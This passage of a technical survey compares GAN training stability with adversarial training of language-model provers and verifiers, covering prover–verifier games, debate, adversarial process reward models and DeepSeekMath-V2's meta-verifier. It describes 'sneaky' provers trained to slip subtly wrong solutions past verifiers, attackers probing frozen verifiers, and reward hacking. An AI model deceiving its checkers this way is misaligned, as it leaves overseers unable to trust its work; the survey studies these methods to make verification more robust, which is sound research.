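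The mixture of old solutions therefore serves the same purpose as Shrivastava and colleagues' buffer. It also resembles fictitious play, a method from 1950s game theory in which each player repeatedly plays the best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. In zero-sum games with a finite number of strategies, those averages approach an equilibrium even if the players keep switching strategies. That result doesn't cover Kirchner and colleagues' loop, because the prover responds only to the latest verifier, not to past ones, and the game is only partly adversarial.

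The verifier's training mixture has a fixed total size and draws equally from the provers of earlier rounds, so each earlier prover's share shrinks as rounds go by. A trick that only one prover used will appear in fewer and fewer examples, and after enough rounds the verifier might begin to get worse at detecting it.

### Rising resistance and a late fall in accuracy

Restarting the prover allows a fair comparison of verifiers, because every prover begins from the same weights. In the main experiment, the sneaky prover needed more training steps in each successive round before fewer than 10 per cent of its solutions were correct. At the end of each early round, its wrong solutions still scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

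The sneaky prover's published solutions changed in a more consistent direction than one would expect from simple cycling, where the number of steps would rise and fall and crude tricks would come back. In a first-round solution to a problem about how long John spends on three exams, the prover wrongly adds 45 and 90 to get 110, multiplies 3 by 60 to get 150, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. A later solution, to a problem about how much two flatmates will each pay for paint, correctly adds the areas to get 1,150 square feet, but then divides by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. This rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and the rest follows correctly from that mistake.

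Kirchner and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating within each solution stayed very low. This is consistent with later solutions having fewer but equally serious errors.

Restarts and this kind of mixture do not guarantee steady improvement, since progress was less regular with the CGC reward even though the loop used both.

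The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose during a round but fell towards the end. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this may be because one model plays both roles. Training the sneaky role makes wrong solutions more likely, and some of that change could carry over to the helpful role through the shared weights. Sharing weights could also slow the sneaky prover down, in which case the rising number of steps might be weak evidence about the verifier.

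To check this second possibility, they trained separate provers only in the sneaky role, with three different rewards. These attackers also generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds, so the verifiers had become harder to fool, at least for attackers of this kind. This test doesn't show why the helpful prover's accuracy fell. To find out, one would need to train a helpful prover with its own weights and see whether the late fall disappears.

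In the main experiment, the verifier became steadily harder to fool partly because of tuning. Kirchner and colleagues chose the proportions of old and new solutions by checking whether resistance increased over the rounds, using a verifier of the same size as in that experiment, one thousandth of the prover's size. They used the same proportions for verifiers of other sizes without retuning, and many of those also became harder to fool. They don't report a run in which the verifier trained only on the latest prover's solutions, so it is unclear how much the old ones helped.

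### The same loss in two games

The pairwise part of Kirchner and colleagues' verifier loss is

−log σ(V(correct) − V(incorrect))

This is R3GAN's discriminator loss with "correct" in place of "real" and "incorrect" in place of "generated". The resemblance is very weak evidence that the verifier shares R3GAN's stability.

R3GAN's convergence result depends on gradient penalties, which the verifier's loss lacks. That loss instead penalises squared scores to keep them centred on zero. In the Dirac-GAN, such a penalty would have almost no effect near the equilibrium, because the real sample's score is always 0 and the generated sample's is ψθ, the product of two small numbers. The result also applies to two players that update continuously, whereas Kirchner and colleagues freeze the verifier while the prover trains. In preliminary experiments, they found that an ordinary loss on separate solutions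 led to much the same overall dynamics, and they chose the pairwise version for engineering convenience.

GAD, the method for imitating a stronger model, is a more direct test. Its discriminator uses the same pairwise loss and trains continuously, as in a GAN, but its accuracy fell below chance several times in a run that Ma and colleagues examined.

A gradient penalty is hard to transfer to text because there are no small steps between tokens. Developers could penalise the verifier's slope with respect to the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. But the prover learns from the scores of finished solutions, not from that slope, so a verifier with a gentle slope might still give it widely different rewards for similar solutions.

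### Replaying old answers

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues published persistent negatives, a method that adds the history buffer to GAD. Each stored comparison keeps its original prompt, the teacher's answer and an old student answer. Stored comparisons replace half the new ones, so the amount of discriminator training stays the same. The student still learns only from the scores of its new answers.

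Ma and colleagues show why old answers make the reward less volatile. The best possible discriminator gives an answer a score of

log(teacher's probability / probability in the student data)

plus a constant for the prompt. In one of their examples, the teacher gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and answer B 20 per cent, while the student currently does the reverse. A discriminator trained only on new answers scores A above B by log 16, or about 2.77. Suppose that recent versions of the student gave each answer half the time. Mixing old and new answers equally gives 35 per cent A and 65 per cent B, and the gap falls to about 2.01. The discriminator still prefers A, but it reacts less strongly to the student's latest swing.

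Old answers also introduce bias, because they came from earlier versions of the student. Ma and colleagues prove that the mixture estimates the ideal reward better if the reduction in random error outweighs this bias, and their results suggest that it does in practice. Over the 748 adversarial updates of one run, replay lowered the standard deviation of the discriminator's accuracy from 0.087 to 0.068 and raised its lowest value from 0.414 to 0.461. Ordinary GAD was not very unstable even without replay. Its accuracy fell below chance six times, in less than 1 per cent of the measurements, and its average accuracy was 0.894, compared with 0.903 with replay.

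The evidence that students improved is broader. Replay did better in all 24 combinations of two students, three judge models and four sets of prompts, although these results are not independent because the judges scored the same answers. It remains uncertain whether smoother training caused the improvement. Each discriminator judged a different student, so the accuracy figures reflect changes in both the discriminator and the student.

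The buffer is also small, holding only 4,096 comparisons, or 16 training steps' worth. It can soften a sudden swing, but if a fault disappears for 100 steps and then returns, the buffer will no longer contain any examples of it. Kirchner and colleagues' mixture, by contrast, keeps examples from every earlier round.

### Anticipating the other player's move

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* changes the update rule. In its method, APRM, a generator rewrites a correct step of a mathematical solution as a wrong one, and a reward model judges whether the step is correct. The reward model gets 1 for a right judgement and −1 for a wrong one. The generator gets 1 if its wrong step passes as correct, 0 if the reward model catches it, and −1 if the step isn't wrong. A program checks the generator's steps against the reference solution. The players take turns, and each gets five updates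 while the other is frozen.

Ordinary gradient methods can cycle or diverge in such a game, so APRM uses optimistic updates. Each player takes twice its current gradient and subtracts its previous one. This equals the current gradient plus the latest change in it, and so serves as a guess at the next gradient. In the product game with steps of 0.1, the updates become

new x = x − 0.1(2y − previous y)

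new y = y + 0.1(2x − previous x)

With this change, the squared distance shrinks by about 1 per cent per step instead of growing by 1 per cent. After 100 steps it is about 0.37 times its starting value, close to the result with a gradient penalty of 0.2.

APRM also gives both players a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over more outputs. Both terms have a damping effect like that of a penalty on x² or y². However, the KL penalty pulls a model towards its starting point, which is usually not the equilibrium of the original game, so it also changes where the players settle.

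The APRM paper removed the optimistic updates and the entropy bonus in turn. It then measured how accurately a separate language model solved problems when the resulting reward model guided it:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full APRM | 85.2% |
| Without the entropy bonus | 80.9% |
| Without optimistic updates | 79.2% |
| Without either | 78.4% |

Both seem to help, but removing the two together lowers accuracy barely more than removing optimistic updates alone, so they may correct much the same problem. The results include only final accuracy, so they don't show whether the versions without these features were cycling.

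APRM's penalties may not be strong enough to make training converge. The paper argues that they make each player's objective curve downwards in that player's own strategy, and that training therefore converges quickly to a unique equilibrium. That inference holds in a zero-sum game, where the terms for the players' effects on each other cancel. APRM's game isn't zero-sum, so the terms need not cancel, and the penalties would have to outweigh them. For example, suppose one player controls x, the other controls y, and each tries to maximize xy minus a small multiple of the square of its own number. Each objective curves downwards in its player's own number, yet from x = 1 and y = 1 both numbers grow without limit. The paper does not claim that training finds the equilibrium.

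APRM also trains its reward model on wrong steps from past versions of the generator, to prevent forgetting, but its ablations did not test this. The paper does show how the generator's errors changed on one problem, about a die with faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, its calculations were correct, but it took a simple average of two probabilities when it needed a weighted one. The errors became subtler, as they did in the sneaky prover's solutions, though this is a single chosen example.

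### Buffers, extra updates and clipped rewards

Other methods combine several stabilisers, which makes it hard to tell which ones matter. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a discriminator on expert reasoning and used its scores as a language model's reward. Inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward from examples of good behaviour.

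The discriminator first trained alone for 250 steps. During the next 400 steps, which were adversarial, it received three updates for every update of the language model and trained on a buffer of the 50 most recent batches. Clipping the rewards kept any single token from receiving an extreme value.

The Dirac-GAN suggests why extra discriminator updates can help, and why they may need some damping. With a gradient penalty, enough updates bring the discriminator's slope to about −θ/(2γ) for the current θ, and the generator then moves straight towards 0 without circling. Without a penalty, a steeper slope always lowers the discriminator's loss unless θ is 0, so more updates only make the slope steeper.

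Fanconi and colleagues tested the clipping with limits of 1, 3, 5 and 10 in either direction. A small model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 57, 54, 58 and 52 per cent respectively, and 58 per cent with no limit, so clipping made little difference once the other measures were in place. They did not run ablations on the buffer or the extra updates.

How often the discriminator gave a reward had a much larger effect. Fanconi and colleagues compared one score for the whole solution with a score every 15 tokens and a score for every token. The accuracies on grade-school mathematics were:

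| Model | One score per solution | Every 15 tokens | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 85.8% | 78.8% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 80.6% | 67.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.4% | 87.8% | 89.6% |

Across three datasets, a single score was best in seven of nine cases. Fanconi and colleagues think that scoring every token amplifies the discriminator's mistakes and makes the rewards noisier. In some runs, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy on test problems did not. Training can therefore fail even when the reward curve is smooth, because the two models may be settling into a state that has little to do with correct reasoning.

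How the discriminator's examples were labelled mattered about as much. Fanconi and colleagues at first labelled all expert solutions positive and all the model's solutions negative, as in a GAN, and a three-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 31 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 56 per cent when they labelled the model's solutions positive if the final answer matched the expert's. This change makes the discriminator more like a verifier. Because good solutions from the model no longer count as negative, training also rewards the discriminator less for finding superficial differences as the model improves.

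VARL, the method in *Right in the Right Way*, remained somewhat unstable. When its discriminator read full stories, story length swung in a way that looks much like the product game. Length is roughly a single number, like x, and the discriminator's preference for longer or shorter stories behaves like y. Having the discriminator read summaries instead probably steadied training by making it harder for the discriminator to respond to length, not by adding damping.

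VARL's brief rise in hacking can similarly be read as a single overshoot. We would expect hacking to return in an undamped game, but it stayed low, and the paper did not test why.

### Correct incentives, failed training

All these remedies assume that the players are heading for a good equilibrium and need help reaching it. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) studied a game in which theory supported that assumption but training still failed.

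They used prover–estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025. A prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one to divide further, ideally one whose estimate is badly wrong. This continues until a claim is simple enough for a trusted judge to check. In theory, if the estimator's probabilities are accurate on average, an honest prover can expect a positive reward and a dishonest one a negative reward.

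Guan and Hou applied this to questions about long passages. Both players began as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and larger commercial models acted as the trusted judge. The estimator's penalty was the squared difference between its probability and the truth, so a probability of 0.8 for a true claim brought a penalty of 0.04. The prover earned reward for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct final answers. The estimator trained in every iteration and the prover in every fifth.

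The rewards followed the theory closely, but Guan and Hou report that the debate consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The players either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that gradient training may be unable to reach a good equilibrium even when one exists. The product game is a simpler example, since its equilibrium is obvious but simultaneous gradient steps move away from it.

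The order of play may have contributed. Guan and Hou describe the prover as the leader and the estimator as the follower. In Anil and colleagues' analysis of prover–verifier games, a prover that leads may do best by sending worthless messages, which resembles the uninformative exchanges in this experiment. Debate has different rules and rewards from those games, so their analysis may not apply.

The experiment is also small. Guan and Hou argue that scale is not the only problem, because they can match the failures to theoretical assumptions that their trained models violated. But a one-billion-parameter model may be too weak to divide claims sensibly or estimate their probabilities. In test runs without training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Training lasted at most 100 iterations, which allowed only 20 prover updates. A longer run with a more capable estimator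 would help show whether the failures come from how the players learn or from a lack of ability.

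## How strong should the verifier be compared with the prover?

The estimator in Guan and Hou's debates may have been too weak for its role. GAN researchers more often had the opposite problem, a discriminator so strong that the generator stopped learning. Language-model provers can run into a version of this problem, but it arises differently. The best size for a verifier also depends on its purpose.

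### When the discriminator wins too easily

In theory, the discriminator should be as good as possible, because the generator's loss measures the distance between the real and generated distributions only when the discriminator is optimal. In practice, the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator improves, as Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) point out in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through its data, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The new discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps. Its error fell quickly towards zero even against the generator from the longest run, whose images were very good.

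Arjovsky and Bottou's explanation is geometric. A 64 by 64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, but a generator that starts from, say, 100 random numbers can vary its images in at most 100 independent ways. Its images therefore form a thin sheet within the space of all possible images, and real photographs seem to do the same. Two such sheets almost never coincide, even if they are very close together. They proved that a discriminator can then separate the two sets perfectly, giving 1 to real images and 0 to generated ones. Its score is constant around almost every image, so it provides no gradient for improving the generator.

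How a nearly perfect discriminator affects the generator depends on the generator's loss. If the discriminator gives a generated image a probability D of 0.001, the slope of the loss with respect to the discriminator's raw output has a magnitude of 0.001 under the original loss, log(1 − D), and 0.999 under the non-saturating loss, −log D, which Goodfellow and colleagues used in practice. But the generator's update also depends on how the discriminator's output changes with each pixel, and a nearly perfect discriminator gives poor information about that. The gradient of −log D is the gradient of D divided by −D, so at D = 0.001 any error in the gradient of D becomes 1,000 times larger.

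Both problems appeared in the experiment. After 4,000 discriminator steps, the generator's gradient under the original loss had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude. Under the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew and became noisier, and the updates made the images noticeably worse. Arjovsky and Bottou also proved that if the errors in the discriminator and in its gradient are independent random noise, the updates have infinite variance, though they acknowledge that this independence assumption is too strong.

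### More steps, fewer steps and bigger networks

If the discriminator is too strong, it can be trained less, but Goodfellow and colleagues warned that training the generator for too long against an outdated discriminator causes mode collapse. Using separate learning rates for the two networks changes the balance without changing the number of steps, and it improved FID in Heusel and colleagues' experiments. Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding random noise to both real and generated images so that their distributions overlap. Gradient penalties also keep the discriminator's feedback usable.

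Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) argued against weakening the discriminator when it overpowers the generator, because only an optimal discriminator correctly estimates the ratio between the real and generated densities. If an overconfident discriminator made the gradients too large, Goodfellow preferred label smoothing, which trains the discriminator towards a value such as 0.9 instead of 1 for real images. He reported that taking several discriminator steps per generator step usually brought no clear improvement, although by the same reasoning it should help.

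Discriminators were also usually deeper than generators, and sometimes wider. Goodfellow suggested that estimating the density ratio might require a large network. Alternatively, generators suffering from mode collapse might not use all their capacity, so enlarging them would help little. Shrinking StyleGAN2's discriminator also did more harm than good in tests by Karras and colleagues, so it seems better to keep a GAN's discriminator large and stabilise its feedback another way.

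### What a prover needs from its verifier

A perfect verifier gives 1 to every correct solution and 0 to every incorrect one, so its scores are as flat as a perfect discriminator's. This flatness harms a prover much less than it harms a GAN's generator, because reinforcement learning compares the scores of different solutions and doesn't need a slope at any one of them. If the prover solves a problem 30 per cent of the time, a batch of eight solutions has a 94 per cent chance of containing both correct and incorrect ones. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about 0.8 per cent of batches contain a correct solution. In the rest, every solution scores 0 and the prover learns nothing, even though the verifier has made no mistakes.

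Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for the outputs a particular language model is likely to write. Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, which depends only on how they rank those outputs. Suppose half of a prover's solutions are correct. A verifier that gives 0.9 to correct solutions and 0.1 to incorrect ones has a reward variance of 0.16. One that gives 0.501 and 0.499 ranks the solutions equally well, but its variance is only 0.000001.

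They proved that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

In this example, the minimum time for the second verifier is about 54 times that for the first. For a simplified kind of language model, they also proved that learning from a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than learning from one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly. The inaccurate model can still work if it scores one good output far above the rest. In experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters, training on a learned reward sometimes gave better results than training on the true one.

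Rescaling the scores can strengthen a weak signal. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms subtract the batch average from each score and divide by the standard deviation, which turns 0.501 and 0.499 into 1 and −1. The SRC reward has a similar effect. If the batch average is 0.5, a correct solution from the helpful prover earns 0.001 if it scores 0.501, but −1 if it scores 0.499. As with the non-saturating GAN loss, a small difference may be mostly noise, which rescaling also magnifies.

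Reward variance depends on both the prover and the verifier, so a verifier that trains one prover well may train another poorly. This is a reason to choose the two together. The sneaky prover is a special case, because a verifier that gives all of that prover's wrong solutions the same low score may simply be sound.

### Varying the verifier's size

Kirchner and colleagues tested verifiers ranging from a ten-thousandth of the prover's size to the same size. They measured size by pretraining computation, so the difference in parameter count was probably smaller. If developers increase parameters and training text in proportion, a model with a thousandth of the computation has about a thirtieth of the parameters.

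The experiments varied the size in two versions of the game. One has helpful and sneaky roles and uses the SRC reward. The other, called iterative goodharting, rewards the prover based only on the verifier's score.

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | With helpful and sneaky roles | Rewarding only the verifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers, degenerate text | Smaller gain in robustness |
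| 1/1,000 | Verifier became more robust over the rounds | Smaller gain, with some later loss |
| 3/1,000 to 1/100 | Much the same as at 1/1,000 | Largest gain |
| Equal | No gain in robustness, accurate provers, solutions hard to follow | Smaller gain |

In the game with roles, training went much the same way with verifiers up to about 1/60 of the prover's size. A published solution from the first round with the smallest verifier shows what "degenerate" means here. The problem is about Aliya, Shawna and Shawna's father, and the correct answer is the father's age, 45. The solution begins with repeated promises to introduce useful notations and concepts. It then treats the ages as sums of money, calculates 3 times 5 as 190, adds 300 and gets 385 dollars.

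Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier can be too weak to check solutions. Its scores then depend on something other than correctness, so training a prover to maximise them does little to make its solutions understandable. They also suggest that when the verifier is as large as the prover, a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes because the two models are so similar. This similarity would matter less in a GAN, where the generator is trained with the discriminator's gradients.

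An equal-sized verifier may also solve the problems itself, in which case training would put little pressure on the prover to write clearly. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only for correct answers, without a verifier, it also became accurate and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Weak pressure to write clearly could explain the poor legibility, but not why the verifier failed to become more robust.

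The results at the two extremes are less certain than those in between. Kirchner and colleagues say that poor settings may have caused the failures, because they tuned the mixture of old and new solutions only for the verifier at 1/1,000. In a pilot study, ten people judged the solutions written for the equal-sized verifier. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

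The results at the extremes are also less clear with iterative goodharting, since even the smallest and largest verifiers generally became somewhat more robust. Among verifiers up to 1/100 of the prover's size, larger ones needed fewer rounds to last the full 8,000 steps. The equal-sized verifier may have gained less partly because it started with fewer errors to correct. Both versions suggest that a verifier somewhat smaller than the prover works well, but the exact limits could change with other settings or harder problems.

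### A verifier that stands in for a person

If a verifier only needs to catch wrong answers, the GAN advice to use a large judge seems sensible, since larger verifiers were harder to attack.

The advice may reverse if the verifier stands in for a person who is less capable than the prover. A strong verifier might accept "the father is 45" without explanation because it can do the multiplication itself. A weak one may need the solution to state that Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9 and her father is 5 × 9 = 45. If the prover must write out these steps to score well, its solutions may also become easier for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues used small verifiers partly for this reason. They expected human feedback to become less adequate for advanced systems, and varying the verifier's size also let them study how legibility depends on the difference in ability between prover and verifier.

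The evidence for this is limited. In the main experiment, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately in later rounds, but the verifier was always 1/1,000 of the prover's size. Nobody repeated the human test with other verifier sizes, so we don't know which size best represents a person. The problems were also grade-school mathematics, which most adults can solve given enough time, but the 45-second limit made people weaker judges. The best verifier for a hurried reader may not be the best one for an expert checking a long proof.

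One verifier may not be enough to get both reliable checking and clear writing. Developers could train the prover against a small verifier and then use a larger one to check its solutions.

### Waiting for the generator to catch up

A developer can also manage the balance during training. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, built a system that plays chords along with a live melody. When they trained it only to fit its chords to the melody and follow some simple rules, it tended to repeat a few safe chords, so they added a discriminator that compares its chord sequences with ones from real songs.

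The added reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's probability that a sequence is real. This is the original GAN generator loss with its sign changed, so it too barely changes when the discriminator is confident that a sequence is fake. Raising D from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the reward by only 0.009, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 1.6. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't by itself keep the signal from vanishing if the developer chooses a reward like this one.

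To keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead, Wu and colleagues updated it once for every five of the music model's first 200 updates. After that, they updated it only when the average added reward over the last three updates exceeded 1.0, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63 if every sequence gets the same score. They updated the discriminator 40 times in the first phase and 27 times during the music model's remaining 800 updates, or about once every 30.

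With the discriminator, the effective number of distinct chord patterns rose from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 in real songs. The share of melody notes that fitted the current chord also rose slightly, from 47.6 to 49.7 per cent. These gains show that the discriminator helped, but Wu and colleagues did not compare their update schedule with a fixed one, so it is unclear whether the timing of the updates contributed.

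They did find that giving the discriminator more information could make it worse at training the generator. When the discriminator received the melody as well as the chords, the number of patterns fell to 23.5 and the share of fitting notes to 46.7 per cent. They suspect the discriminator had begun to memorise particular pairs of melodies and chords.

Kirchner and colleagues' main experiment uses a similar trigger. They end a round once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions are as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones, and only then train a new verifier. The trigger for training a new verifier has to depend on wrong solutions, because a rise in the average score could mean only that the helpful prover is writing better solutions, which is no reason to change the verifier.

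### Keeping a verifier ahead with more computation

A verifier can be a better judge than the prover without being larger. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write and check mathematical proofs in ordinary language. The prover starts each training cycle from the verifier's latest weights, so the two are the same size. The verifier's advantage comes from the extra computation the team uses for checking.

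The verifier writes an analysis of a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. At first, it learned from mathematicians' scores. But it could receive full reward for the right score even if it reported faults that didn't exist, so the team trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported faults were real. Feedback from the meta-verifier raised the average quality rating of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing how accurately the verifier scored proofs.

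As the proof writer improved, its errors became harder to find in a single reading. The team therefore had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check every analysis that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the team labelled the proof correct. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two cycles, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements when checked.

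Repeating the analysis makes it more likely that an error is found. Suppose one analysis has a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular error. If the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 57 per cent with eight analyses and 99.9 per cent with 64. But repetition also produces false alarms. If 5 per cent of analyses wrongly report a fault in a correct proof, the chance of at least one false report among 64 analyses is 96 per cent, which is why the process needs the meta-verifier.

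The team also trained the proof writer to judge its own work. Without this training, it tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. If the output follows the required format, the reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score depends on how close the model's own mark is to the verifier's and on whether the faults the model reports are real. A worthless proof that the model rates as perfect earns 0, but the same proof earns 0.24 if the model describes its faults accurately. A correct proof that the model rates as correct earns 1.

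Given a large amount of computation to write and check proofs, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own judgement. However, Shao and colleagues did not compare their method with a version that skipped the repeated checking during training, so it is unclear how much that checking helped.

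These results don't contradict Kirchner and colleagues' finding about equal-sized verifiers, because the setups differ. DeepSeek's verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a score and was first trained on experts' judgements of whole proofs. DeepSeek also doesn't reward any prover for getting wrong proofs accepted, and it aims to produce correct proofs rather than to make them clear to a weaker reader.

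Repeated checking helps only with errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If every analysis misses the same faulty step, the process labels the proof correct, and the next verifier learns to accept that step. Because the prover starts from the verifier's weights, it may well make errors that the verifier consistently misses. Mathematicians could catch some of them by regularly reviewing a sample of the proofs that passed every check.

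## How can anyone tell whether the training has worked?

A GAN's loss can stay flat while its images improve, because each network's opponent is improving too. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) converted the usual GAN loss into an estimate of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated images. As one generator's images got better, the estimate stayed constant or rose. It often stayed near the divergence's maximum, log 2 (about 0.69), whether the images were good or the generator was producing a single nonsensical image over and over.

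In the product game, the loss alone isn't enough to tell whether the players have reached equilibrium. Suppose x and y must both lie between −1 and 1. The loss, xy, is 0 at the equilibrium, where x and y are both 0. It is also 0 when x is 0 and y is 1, but that isn't an equilibrium, because the player who controls x could lower the loss to −1 by changing x to −1.

*Wasserstein GAN* replaced the loss with an estimate of the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. The new loss correlated with image quality in tests with three combinations of networks. But it can't be used to rank models whose discriminators have different designs, because the design changes the scale of the estimate.

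Later work weakened the case for relying on this loss. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) found that when the discriminator had only 1,000 handwritten digits to learn from, its losses on training and held-out images diverged, and the loss no longer reliably indicated quality. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) argues that successful Wasserstein GANs work because they don't estimate the Wasserstein distance well. The true distance compares images pixel by pixel, which poorly matches how people judge similarity.

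### Outside measures and equal budgets

FID compares generated and real images using a network that isn't trained alongside the generator, so the score doesn't depend on a changing opponent. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues found in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017) that FID worsens sharply when whole classes of image are missing. They also suspected that artifacts designed for the Inception network could fool it, and a "memory GAN" that only stored the training images would get a perfect score. A single score also combines quality and variety. The *StudioGAN* benchmark (2022), which offers seven evaluation measures, found that StyleGAN2 tended to make more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN.

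Even a good measure gives misleading comparisons if researchers tune one method more than another. Lucic and colleagues compared seven GAN variants using the same generator design and 100 randomly chosen settings for each variant on each dataset. They then retrained the best version of each 50 times from different random weights. Reproducing the experiments takes nearly seven years of computation on a single graphics processor. These are the average FIDs for four of the variants, where lower is better:

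| Variant | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN, non-saturating loss | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the original GAN. WGAN-GP, for example, was the best of the seven GANs on faces and the worst on digits. The Wasserstein GAN had a lower (better) average score than the original on all four datasets, but only by 0.1 on digits. Because a weaker variant with a large tuning budget could beat a stronger one with a small budget, Lucic and colleagues recommended reporting the range of results that a given budget produces rather than the single best score.

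Tuning may also account for some of SRC's advantage over CGC in prover–verifier games. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the verifier's mixture of old and new solutions for the SRC reward, then used the same mixture with CGC.

### Training a new opponent against a frozen network

Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed a measure that needs no outside network. It freezes the generator and trains the strongest possible discriminator against it, then freezes the original discriminator and trains the strongest possible generator. If M is the training objective, u the generator's weights and v the discriminator's, the duality gap is

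max over v′ of M(u, v′) − min over u′ of M(u′, v)

The gap is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In the product game it equals |x| + |y|, so it is 0 at the equilibrium and 1 when x is 0 and y is 1, even though the loss is the same in both states.

To keep the estimate fair, Grnarova and colleagues used separate data for training the GAN, finding the new opponents and measuring the gap. On simple artificial data, the gap fell to zero in successful runs and was large or unstable when the generator kept switching between kinds of output. In another run, the generator ended up producing only a single handwritten digit. The failure could be detected because the gap stayed well above zero, even though it was flat. On natural images, the gap closely followed FID.

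*On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) points out that calculating the duality gap exactly is NP-hard. In practice, researchers therefore train the new opponents for a limited number of steps. If these opponents are weaker than the strongest possible ones, the estimated gap is smaller than the true gap.

Anil and colleagues used a similar test for verifiers. A verifier that relies on the prover's "tell" will fail once the tell changes, however accurate it was during training, so they froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. In the first, they continued to train the prover, which chooses one strategy for all inputs. In the second, they took the prover's message for each input and adjusted it directly with a powerful optimiser to raise the verifier's score. Here the attacker sees the input before choosing how to attack. These attacks correspond to the two orders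 of play in which every equilibrium is a sound and complete protocol.

Anil and colleagues report precision, normally the share of acceptances that are right, and recall, the share of true claims that the verifier accepts. They tested verifiers on the erasure channel game and the coloured grids, against a retrained prover and against adjusted messages. Verifiers from adversarial training had a precision of 1.0 in every test except the one with adjusted messages on the coloured grids, where it was 0.99. Verifiers trained with a cooperative prover had a precision of 0 in all four tests. Recall was 1.0 throughout.

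A verifier can't have a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0 under the usual definitions, because if it accepts every true claim, some of its acceptances are correct. Anil and colleagues also call the precision figure specificity, which is the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, and they probably measured that. If so, the cooperative verifiers accepted every claim, true or false.

Both tasks are very small. In the erasure game, the prover has only 16 tokens to choose from, so a researcher could settle whether the verifier is sound by trying them all. There are too many possible written solutions to do this. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that there may be wrong proofs that the verifier would accept but that are hard to find.

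### New attackers against language-model verifiers

Kirchner and colleagues ran their sneaky-only attackers against frozen verifiers from five rounds. One attacker was rewarded with SRC, one with CGC, and one only for the verifier's score. The last two rewards had not been used in training the verifiers.

An SRC or CGC attack counted as successful when 95 per cent of the attacker's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. A score-only attack counted as successful when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20 per cent. After round 0, the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against the verifier that had 1/100 of the prover's computation. The SRC and score-only attackers could still exploit the verifier that had 1/1,000 of the prover's computation until round 4.

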